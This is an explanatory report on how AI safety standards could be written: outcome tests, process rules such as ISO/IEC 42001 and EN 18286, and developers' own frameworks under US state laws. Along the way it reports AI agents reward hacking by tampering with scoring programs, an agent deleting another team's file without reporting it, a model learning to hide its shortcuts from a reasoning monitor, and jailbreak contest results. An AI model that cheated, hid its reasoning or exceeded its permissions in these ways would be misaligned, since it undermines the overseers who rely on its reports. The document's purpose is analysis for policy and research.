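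In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) built an automatic test from three of these documents. They split the documents into 118 statements and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write prompts for each. For the statement that a model should be "rationally optimistic", GPT-4.1 wrote a prompt about a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. They kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all, and gave them to 16 models from six developers. Another model then judged whether each response complied with the statement.

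Their main measure uses each developer's own model to judge compliance with that developer's rules. They reason that a model should at least satisfy a judge from its own developer. Anthropic's models complied 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Averaging the verdicts of three judges from different companies gave similar results.

Ahmed and colleagues chose the prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of ChatGPT's everyday answers broke OpenAI's rules. The ranking is also shaky, because each developer was scored against a different document. Google's was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Google probably never promised that its Gemini models would follow them. If regulators set a pass mark for this score, a developer could raise its score by publishing easier rules.

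The wording of the rules affects the results too. Under OpenAI's document, a refusal should usually be one sentence and never preachy, which the judges found easy to mark. Another statement required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, and the judges failed them for being too specific, although the explanations arguably served the statement's purpose of preventing harm.

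OpenAI has since moved the Model Spec away from narrow rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A judge applying these values would probably accept the CPR instructions. But marking a response for "care" is much harder than counting the sentences in a refusal, so the result depends more on the judge.

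Worked examples could reduce that problem. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, which are also the cases where two assessors are most likely to disagree. OpenAI accepts that its current models don't fully follow the revised Model Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), so they would fail a standard that required complete conformity.

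### Telling models apart from outside

Outside tests can reveal large differences between models even without a pass mark. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

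Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

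Google's two results are probably the best argument here for testing products. Google made both models, presumably under much the same management procedures, so a certificate for those procedures could have covered both. Yet one model cheated almost eight times as often as the other. Gray Swan didn't have to know how Google trained either model to find this difference.

It did have to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at this. Efroni therefore builds a detectable cheat into each task, so that a program can tell whether the agent used it. For example, an evaluator might leave the answers in a file the agent should not open and log every attempt to open it. This makes the verdict much harder to dispute, though a model may also find cheats that nobody planted.

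The tracker also covers deliberate misuse, where testers have to keep up with attackers. Gray Swan pays members of the public to find new ways around models' safeguards. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. The Wi-Fi Alliance might have found the WPA2 flaw sooner if it had run a similar contest.

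Turning such results into a requirement would still involve some guesswork. A 5 per cent limit on cheating would pass Claude Fable 5.2 and fail Gemini 4 Neon, but nobody knows how much damage a 5 per cent cheating rate would do in actual use. Helmet regulators, by contrast, can relate the force of an impact to head injuries. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so a developer that failed could not easily check whether the test was fair.

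### A limit on capability

A standard could also set a numerical threshold at which a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its model crossed the threshold. Perplexity is one possible measure of capability.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability the model gave each word before seeing it. Suppose the probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, which is a kind of average. Perplexity is one divided by this average, so here it is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. In general, for *n* words with probabilities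 *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

This test needs no judge, and the assessor doesn't have to know how the developer trained the model. But the assessor does need the model's probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show, and a set of texts the model hasn't already seen. Different models also divide text into different units, so the standard would have to convert their scores to a common measure, such as perplexity per character. Even fairly small models already beat people at guessing the next word, so the human score is a poor guide to when a model exceeds people at anything else.

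Perplexity also fails to capture much of what makes models capable, especially as agents. Through reinforcement learning, a model can learn to work on a software project for hours without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

The measure would also be easy to game. A developer could train a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping its other skills. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make their models more capable without exceeding the limit. That could make safety worse if the models learned to cheat for their rewards.

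Better measures of capability might answer some of these objections. They still wouldn't show whether a developer's safeguards were adequate.

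## The case for specifying the developer's process

When nobody can measure a result well enough to set a pass mark, a standard can instead require a company to look for dangers and deal with them in an orderly way. An AI developer might have to assess the risks before each large training run, name somebody with the power to stop it, and record that person's decisions. An auditor could check this without knowing how to measure the model's safety.

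Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that the right kind of rule depends on whether the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost, and on how much companies differ. A regulator that can measure the result can set a limit on it. If it can't, but the companies all work in much the same way, it can prescribe one technique for all of them. When results are hard to measure and companies differ, Coglianese and Lazer favour making each company study its own risks and plan how to control them, since it knows its operations far better than an inspector does.

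Food safety is one of their examples. A meat plant can't test every burger for dangerous bacteria, because the test destroys the burger, and plants differ in their layouts and products. American regulators therefore make each plant work out where contamination could happen, choose the steps that control it and set a limit for each step, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The plant then records whether it kept to the limits, and an inspector can check the records against the thermometer.

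Rare or concealed failures in AI are hard to measure. How much the companies differ depends on which ones the standard covers. Thousands of firms build AI into products as different as hiring software and medical devices. Only a handful train the most capable models, and their methods probably have a lot in common, so a regulator with enough staff could study each company. But those methods change too fast for a standard to prescribe one.

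Coglianese and Lazer also worry that a company will plan for its own benefit rather than the public's. An AI developer loses customers if its coding agent deletes their files, but if a criminal uses its model to start an epidemic, other people suffer nearly all the harm. The developer's plan will probably do more to prevent lost files than epidemics, unless a regulator reviews the plan and can insist on changes.

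### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Engineers who write safety-critical software have worked under process rules for decades, because they can't run the software long enough to measure how often it fails. Aviation regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

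DO-178C, the software standard that aviation authorities accept, sorts software into five levels and requires more work where a failure would do more harm. The developer has to meet 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 at Level D, where the effect would be minor. One Level A objective is to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The tester needs a case where both conditions hold, a case where only the first fails and a case where only the second fails.

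IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in industry, has a similar scale. At its highest level, a system in continuous use should have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate this rate for hardware from records of how often components break. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes the same failure whenever the same situation recurs, so for software IEC 61508 instead has tables of development techniques, with recommendations for each level. Formal methods, for example, have no recommendation at the lowest level but are "highly recommended" at the highest, and a company must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique.

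Neither standard could show that these techniques produce a particular failure rate, and DO-178C warns engineers not to treat a software level as one. Regulators accepted DO-178C anyway because the alternative was to keep software out of aircraft or allow it in without a comparable check.

The aviation software standard DO-178C is a good precedent for AI process rules, up to a point. Aviation engineers knew the strengths of their techniques from long experience, and they could read the code. Under DO-178C, they trace it to the requirements that justify it. Nobody can do that for the billions of parameters in a language model. Like DO-178C, an AI standard can require more work on more dangerous systems, but its drafters have far fewer proven techniques to choose from.

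### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international management system standard for AI. It has the same outline as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows those can reuse some of its paperwork. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | Subject | What an auditor might ask to see |
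|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Which products and activities the management system covers, and whose interests the company considered |
| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy that top management has approved, and the names of the people responsible for it |
| 6 | Planning | The company's methods for assessing risks, treating them and judging a system's effects on people and society |
| 7 | Support | Evidence that staff are competent, such as training records |
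| 8 | Operation | The completed risk and impact assessments |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | Records of what went wrong, why, and what the company did about it |

An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where data came from, keeping event logs and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company decides which controls it needs and justifies its choices in a "statement of applicability". One control requires the company to document how it will verify and validate its AI systems and by what criteria, but the company chooses those criteria. A developer that allowed its agents to cheat in 1 per cent of test runs and one that allowed 50 per cent could both formally satisfy this control, although a competent auditor would question the second developer's risk assessment.

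To get a certificate, the company hires a certification body. Its auditors read the documents first, then interview staff and sample the records to see whether the company does what it wrote down. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI. The auditors can see confidential records without publishing them, so certification works for a company that will show its training methods to auditors but not to the public. The auditors don't normally reconstruct a training run or test the model themselves.

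Several large AI companies hold certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024, Google Cloud in December, and Anthropic in January 2025. Microsoft has one that covers its 365 Copilot assistant. Amazon's covers Bedrock, a service through which customers use models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude. The certificate concerns how Amazon manages the service, so a Bedrock customer can't infer from it that anyone audited how those companies trained their models.

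### The European standards

The EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final AI Act, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The article also explains that a standard supporting the Act can't let a provider choose from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote their own quality management standard, EN 18286:2026. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The standard's legal effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says "This standard changes everything".

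The effect comes from a rule called presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks for a standard, and the standards bodies write it. The Commission then checks whether it reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, so the presumption now applies.

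EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can use the standard to show that it has such a system, but doing so doesn't create a presumption that the software is accurate.

Most of the requirements in the October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), specify activities. The provider "shall" maintain and improve its quality management system, identify the laws that apply to its products, and decide on and document a strategy for complying with them. The definitions tie these activities to results. The draft defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the general quality standard, it includes what customers expect. The provider's strategy must also cover the Act's "essential requirements", which the draft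 defines as results to achieve or hazards to deal with, without specifying the technical solution.

The essential requirements listed in the draft are less outcome-based than that description suggests. The first four, a risk management system, data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping, are mostly things the provider does or writes. Transparency and human oversight concern both the product and the people who use it. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are the closest to results a laboratory could measure, but the Act gives no figures for them. The provider can meet each requirement with a harmonised standard, another standard or its own method. In the draft's example, a company that makes AI fall detectors develops its own technical solution from a detailed risk assessment.

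The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, goes a little further towards an outcome rule. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version sent out for comment in May, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The provider of the applicant-ranking software might find that gaps in employment lower an applicant's score, which could shut out women returning from maternity leave. It would estimate how likely and serious this harm was, compare the risk with its criteria for acceptable risk, change the software, test it and assess the remaining risk.

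The requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable is about a result. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and instead requires each provider to set its own objective criteria for acceptability. Providers have to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, so they can't choose any level they like, but two competitors could still set different limits and both conform.

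For most high-risk systems, the provider can also verify its quality management system itself. According to the newsletter article, biometric identification is the case that needs a notified body, an outside assessor approved by an EU government.

Companies still have time to prepare. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement begin on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules begin on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Legislators postponed both dates partly because the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286.

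For general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini, the Commission had not even requested standards by then. It refers developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. The Code also relies heavily on process rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part on who manages severe risks inside a company. A developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. It must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder for an assessor to verify than an organisation chart or a budget.

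### A training rule that no outside test can replace

Some process rules would be useful even if outsiders could run any test they liked on the finished model. One example is a rule against penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning.

Most leading models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A developer can have another model check that text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to tamper with the program that scores the task. This works only if the model being checked writes down what it is doing. If the developer penalises that model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

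In a small Google training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that language about such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

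Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the 26 per cent, the number it took silently roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is only one small run, but Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar pattern in 2025, when a model under this kind of penalty went on cheating and hid its intentions.

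An outsider who tests the finished model can't easily tell whether this has happened. A model that never writes about cheating may never cheat, or its training may have taught it not to mention it. Tests can give some clues. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. A high score on that benchmark would be a reason to trust the written reasoning less, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had penalised that reasoning.

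A drafter could write, "The developer shall not reward or penalise a model for the content of its written reasoning." This is close to a design rule, since it bans a technique, but an assessor would have to check it by examining how the developer works. A signed statement would not be enough, because a developer could apply such a penalty by accident, as Google did, and sign a false statement in good faith.

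An assessor with access to the training system could run a better check by giving the grader the same final answer twice, once with innocent reasoning and once with reasoning that admits to a shortcut, and seeing whether the score changes. This conformance test would cover the developer's training equipment rather than the model. The assessor would also have to confirm that the developer used the same grader in the actual training run. Whether the developer could prove that without revealing the training method is a separate technical problem.

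Developers may want to penalise reasoning that is too long or switches between languages, which the rule as written might forbid, so the drafter would have to decide whether to allow it. The rule also wouldn't prevent training on final answers, which can change the reasoning indirectly, but it would at least stop developers from directly training models to leave things out of their reasoning.

### Incidents during training

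Models can also cause harm before there is a finished product to test, because developers now train them as agents that use computers and sometimes the internet. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is their term for the most advanced AI systems.

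The agencies define both control incidents and near misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative would count. If an attacker had used planted instructions to trick it into the break-in, the agencies would not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause.

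The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A developer should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible and send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. It should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its security. It should also run drills, keep evidence, notify the government of incidents and strengthen containment before restarting an agent.

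This is nearly all process guidance, and it is voluntary. The detailed practices on technical controls set no numbers either. For example, they recommend mechanisms that can stop an agent "rapidly", without defining how fast that is. A standard could turn this into a conformance test by requiring the developer to stop every running agent within, say, one minute during an unannounced drill. The assessor would need on-site access and a way to time the drill, but no information about the reward signals.

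### A certified company can still have an unsafe model

The obvious objection to process rules is that a company can follow all of them and still release a dangerous model. Google Cloud obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2024, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of Gray Swan's test runs in 2026. These results don't show that anyone broke the standard, and the certificate may not have covered that model's training. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence that Google's models were honest would have been wrong.

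The problem could get worse as more customers ask for certificates. A company with a limited safety budget might hire people who are good at preparing for audits rather than at finding faults in models. Its documents would improve, and an auditor who mainly read them would see progress.

Supporters of process rules can reply that a certificate is supposed to show how a company manages risk, and that other rules can deal with the product. The EU's AI Act takes this approach. Article 82 lets authorities demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, so a company can't use its quality management certificate to keep a harmful system on the market.

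Supporters of process requirements can also point out that passing a test doesn't guarantee safety either, and that a test doesn't require anyone to find out why a model failed. Under Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, a company that recognises it has failed to meet a requirement must correct the problem, look for the cause and check that the correction worked. Studies of whether certified companies in other industries have fewer accidents have had mixed results, but a company that never investigates its failures is unlikely to do better.

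That reply depends on what counts as a failure. If Google's own criteria allowed a high rate of cheating, its auditors might have nothing to record. A standard could fix part of this by requiring a company to investigate a bad result from an outside tester as a failure, even if the model met the company's own criteria. At the next annual audit, the auditor could ask what had caused the cheating and whether the rate had come down.

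## The case for holding developers to their own published rules

A regulator that doesn't yet know how safe a frontier model should be can let each developer set and publish its own rules, then fine it if it breaks them. Many leading developers already publish such rules as frontier safety frameworks, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to do so. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and reports signs of a consensus.

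A developer's safety framework is more specific than an ISO/IEC 42001 management system because it names particular dangers, and unlike such a system, anyone can read it. It also suits companies that keep their training secret, because a developer can describe its tests and safeguards without revealing its data or reward signals.

### Disclosure first, detailed rules later

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, argues that legislators who act early on AI may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait leave the public exposed to risks that have already begun to appear. Over the past year, for example, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

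Singer and colleagues think disclosure can ease the dilemma. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so they would design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them. Governments would check the claims and use the evidence to write better rules later.

Suppose five developers each publish a different test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. After two years of results and incident reports, a regulator might see which tests gave the earliest warning and require everyone to use them, whereas a committee choosing on the first day would have had to guess. But the developers would have to report their results in comparable ways, and for the worst harms there may never be enough incidents to show whose test was best.

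Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives incident reports. Singer and colleagues don't treat the current law as final, though, and they want California to build up outside evaluation.

### What an outsider can check in a framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each, it sets a "High" capability threshold and a "Critical" one above it. OpenAI has since revised its safety procedures, but most frameworks have roughly the same parts.

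| Kind of provision | What OpenAI wrote, in brief | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | High for biology: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Partly, with a trial on volunteers, but "meaningful" has no number |
| Capability threshold | Critical for self-improvement: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Only with the company's internal records |
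| Test commitment | Run automated tests on new frontier models, with deeper tests where needed | Partly, from published results; confirming that every test took place requires records |
| Safeguard | Protect a High model against misuse before releasing it | Partly, by attacking the released model, but there is no pass rate |
| Safeguard | Secure the weights of a High model against theft | Only with access to the company's systems |
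| Governance step | An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises; senior leaders decide | Only from minutes and interviews |
| Governance step | Stop developing a Critical model until adequate safeguards exist | Only from inside the company |

For the biology threshold, an assessor could give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then set both a harmless task that requires similar skills. If 15 per cent of the group with the model succeeded and 10 per cent of the other group did, two competent assessors could still disagree about whether the model's help was meaningful. The self-improvement threshold is much more precise, but an outsider would have trouble checking it because the measurements are all inside OpenAI.

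OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had made the announcement, but OpenAI itself would judge the effect on risk.

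### What the state laws make binding

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), the first of the three state laws, applies its framework rules to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

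The law sets the topics but hardly any of the content. The first topic is how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, which doesn't oblige it to adopt any of them. A framework explaining that the company had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided against it would arguably comply. Still, the clause gives a standards body some influence over developers, because one that writes "we follow this standard" must then follow it or risk a fine.

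SB 53 lets a developer redact the published version where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a company could black out the details of a test for biological weapons, but it would have to tell readers that it had done so. The law doesn't provide for anyone to routinely compare the redacted and full versions.

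The rule on false statements may do more than the framework rule. A developer can't make a materially false or misleading claim about how it follows its framework, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The state could act against a company that falsely announced it had run a test, even if the test was poorly designed. The company's own staff are most likely to know that such a claim is false, and SB 53 protects safety employees who report violations.

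New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's law closer to California's (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Illinois rules.

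| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |

New York also created an oversight office that can add reporting and publication requirements, so its law could become stricter without another vote. But the biggest difference is the yearly audit in Illinois. An independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, no earlier US state AI law required independent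 auditors.

California has no such check. Singer and colleagues say its approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues instead that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law mostly supports ARI. The Attorney General can sue, and a state office receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but nobody has the job of inspecting developers. Brundage (2026) makes the same complaint about frontier AI in general, that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

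### The European Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets stricter requirements for a framework's contents than the state laws do. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and explain which safeguards each tier requires. They must also state their criteria for accepting a risk, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria.

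The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories tracked under its own framework, preferring to handle it through other policies. As a signatory to the Code, it still has to include manipulation in its assessments for the EU.

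Developers give the full framework to the EU's AI Office, which can also legally demand documents. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Officials can therefore read material that would be redacted for readers in California. But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as a provider does under the draft European risk management standard.

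### A developer can change its promises

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first frontier safety frameworks, which committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

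Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could well be true, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and the promise was most valuable when it was hard to keep. Anyone who had relied on it as a safety rule found that the company could withdraw it when circumstances changed.

SB 53 doesn't prevent a developer from dropping a commitment before it starts to bind. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. Publication has some value, since customers, employees and legislators can judge the reasons for themselves.

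Anthropic's reason is also an argument for a common standard. If stopping alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, a rule that made all its competitors stop at the same threshold would remove much of the problem. Companies can't achieve this by each following its own document.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company a score on each criterion, with reasons, supporting quotations and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

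The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. To analyse risks, a company should first set a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It should then choose an indicator of risk and an indicator of how well its safeguards work, and link them. For example, a framework might specify that if a model helps more than 20 per cent of novices complete a laboratory task, its filters must block at least 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The company should explain why that would keep the risk within its tolerance, and pause if its filters fall short.

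No company scored above 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they hadn't already thought of, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common around important decisions, including whether to pause. If a company promises only to consider a pause, an auditor can check only that the company discussed it.

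Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Each commitment behind that score had already been made by at least one company, so a rival can't easily call it impossible.

The scores are less objective than the percentages make them look. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which advocates better AI risk management, and they adapted their criteria from a framework that one of them had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They scored what companies had written down, so a company that ignored its own document could outscore a careful developer whose document was short. The study appeared before Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent doesn't describe the current policy.

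Laws that punish broken promises could even make developers' published frameworks vaguer. A company that commits to 200 hours of expert red teaming breaks its framework if it stops at 150, but it faces much less legal risk if it commits only to "appropriate testing." Company lawyers will notice this, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail to counter the incentive to be vague.

### Following the rules and having good enough rules

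ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, distinguishes compliance (whether the developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). The state laws tend to conflate the two.

A framework might require only one afternoon of testing whether a model will help with biological weapons. A developer that ran the test and filed the results would comply, and an auditor checking only compliance would have to pass it, even if the test was useless. The Illinois audit has this limitation because it measures the developer against the law's requirements, and the law lets the developer decide how strong the tests are.

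ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. The regulator would draw on developers' best published commitments, government analysis and independent research. Developers would contribute but wouldn't write the standards. Methods could change as safety science improved, but no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety, so a developer couldn't quietly weaken its own rules in response to competition.

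Private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, because that means comparing a developer's conduct with a fixed text. ARI would never let them judge adequacy, because deciding how much safety is enough also shapes the next set of rules. Government examiners would both test models and inspect developers, and each method can catch problems the other misses. For example, a test can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and nobody responded, while an inspection can reveal that a promised test never took place.

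This would fix the problem of weak promises, but someone in government would again have to know what an adequate framework looks like, and self-written rules were attractive because they avoided that difficulty. ARI proposes starting with what the best developers already do, which is sensible for commitments such as appointing a risk officer. It helps less with loss of control, where Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described research they intended to do, so there may be no good practice yet for a regulator to copy.

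### What developers say in reply

Developers have a fair case for keeping some discretion. If a company had promised in 2024 to rely on one benchmark, its newer models might have passed so easily that the company learned nothing from the result. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain. But a developer could still specify who has the final say on a release and promise to publish its reasons for changing a test.

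Developers don't generally oppose making frameworks compulsory. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed turning the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law that would override state rules, and strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A single national law would be cheaper for OpenAI to follow than three state laws. It would also stop states from setting stricter rules, whereas ARI would let them add to a federal minimum.

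### A standards body run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to write common standards themselves. The idea originally involved government more closely. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body that could vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. FINRA is American brokerage firms' self-regulatory organisation. The Trump administration was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within it.

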